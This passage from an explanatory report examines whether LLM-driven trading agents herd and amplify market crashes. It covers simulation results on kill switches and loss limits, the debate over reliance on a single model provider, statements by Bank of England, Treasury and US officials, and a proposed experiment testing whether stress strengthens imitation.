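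Wang and Saxena found two controls that removed both the false-news crashes and the additional fall in the 2010-sized crash. The first is a halt that freezes an agent's orders without consulting the language model, because the model takes time to answer and may fail to trigger a halt if it is the source of the mistake. The second is a hard loss limit that a separate program enforces. The controls worked in all 15 variations of the simulation Wang and Saxena tried.

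Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found no description of a halt that bypasses the language model. Seven of the systems had released their code, and none of the seven enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. The released code also had no way to send orders to a real market, so a broker that adapted it might add its own limits. Banks may also be unprepared. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

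A loss limit can also make a crash worse if it sells an agent's holdings, because this adds a seller to the market. A limit that blocks further orders instead removes a seller. The drawdown rule in Kohli's model is a loss limit outside the AI, and it helps to cause the selling. Many agents with the same selling limit would sell together even if their models otherwise made different trades.

Researchers also disagree about whether to limit dependence on a single model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so regulators should limit reliance on any one model in advance. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and their argument is purely mathematical, with illustrative numbers. Kohli's results, however, suggest that more providers would not reduce market-wide selling.

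The two positions are partly compatible. In Kohli's simulation, a single compromised provider did about 5.7 times as much damage at the present level of concentration as in a diversified market. Having more providers would therefore limit the effect of a faulty update or an attack on one of them, even if it did not stop agents with similar risk rules from all selling at the same volatility.

### What officials have said and asked for

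The Bank of England has discussed the risk most often. *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), by Jonathan Hall, considers how trading firms' use of AI might affect financial stability. Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He listed herding among the risks to monitor.

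Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was already running simulations to test whether AI agents herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

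In a speech on 30 June called *Agents of change*, Breeden warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) that the Bank of England was studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. They were also considering circuit breakers and kill switches that would restrict or stop trading across a whole market.

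Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a speech listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (others' willingness to trade at stable prices), as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee therefore considered both imitation and shared causes.

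In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Wang and Saxena report that they asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokers. The answers could be useful if they included order data, because brokers can compare accounts run by AI agents with ordinary accounts that trade the same shares.

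The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation among major economies. Kohli lists its 2024 report among those that identify concentration and correlated behaviour as ways AI could threaten stability. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Board. In October 2026, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, told him in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) that a deeper understanding of AI's risks was "critical" to its safe adoption.

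### Whether herding rises under stress

Breeden's warning concerns periods of stress, when there are many sellers and few buyers. The same number of sales then moves the price further, so LLM agents could do more harm even if they imitate one another no more than usual. A stronger claim is that stress makes each agent more likely to imitate the others.

Nagaraj and Lee model this possibility mathematically. In their theory, the agents' reactions multiply an initial shock, and the multiplier grows with how much each agent defers to its peers. In the simple model of imitation used earlier, the multiplier is 1/(1−b), where b is the strength of imitation. If stress raises b from 0.5 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 2 to 5. Because stress reaches all agents at once, their behaviour would become more correlated even without a common fault or news item.

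In an Ising-type population, stress could cause herding abruptly. If stress raised the majority force from 0.8 to 1.5, a small imbalance in a previously balanced market would grow into a lasting majority. Measurements taken in calm conditions would then understate the risk of herding under stress.

No experiment described so far has tested whether this happens. LLMs conform more when they are less certain, and prices are harder to judge in a crisis, so it might. In Wang and Saxena's tests, some agents sold as prices fell, but they may have been reacting to the fall itself. Kohli's agents trade more often after large price moves, but he built that behaviour into the model.

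An experimenter could test whether market stress strengthens imitation by describing the same asset in a calm market and after a sharp fall. Each prompt would also say that either 40 or 60 of 100 other agents were selling, which makes four prompts in total. A general urge to sell in a crisis would raise the agent's selling rate equally at both counts, at least while the rate stays well away from 0% and 100%. Stronger imitation would widen the difference in selling rate between the two counts. If stress raised the majority force from 0.8 to 1.5, about 215 answers to each prompt would be enough to detect the change at two standard errors.
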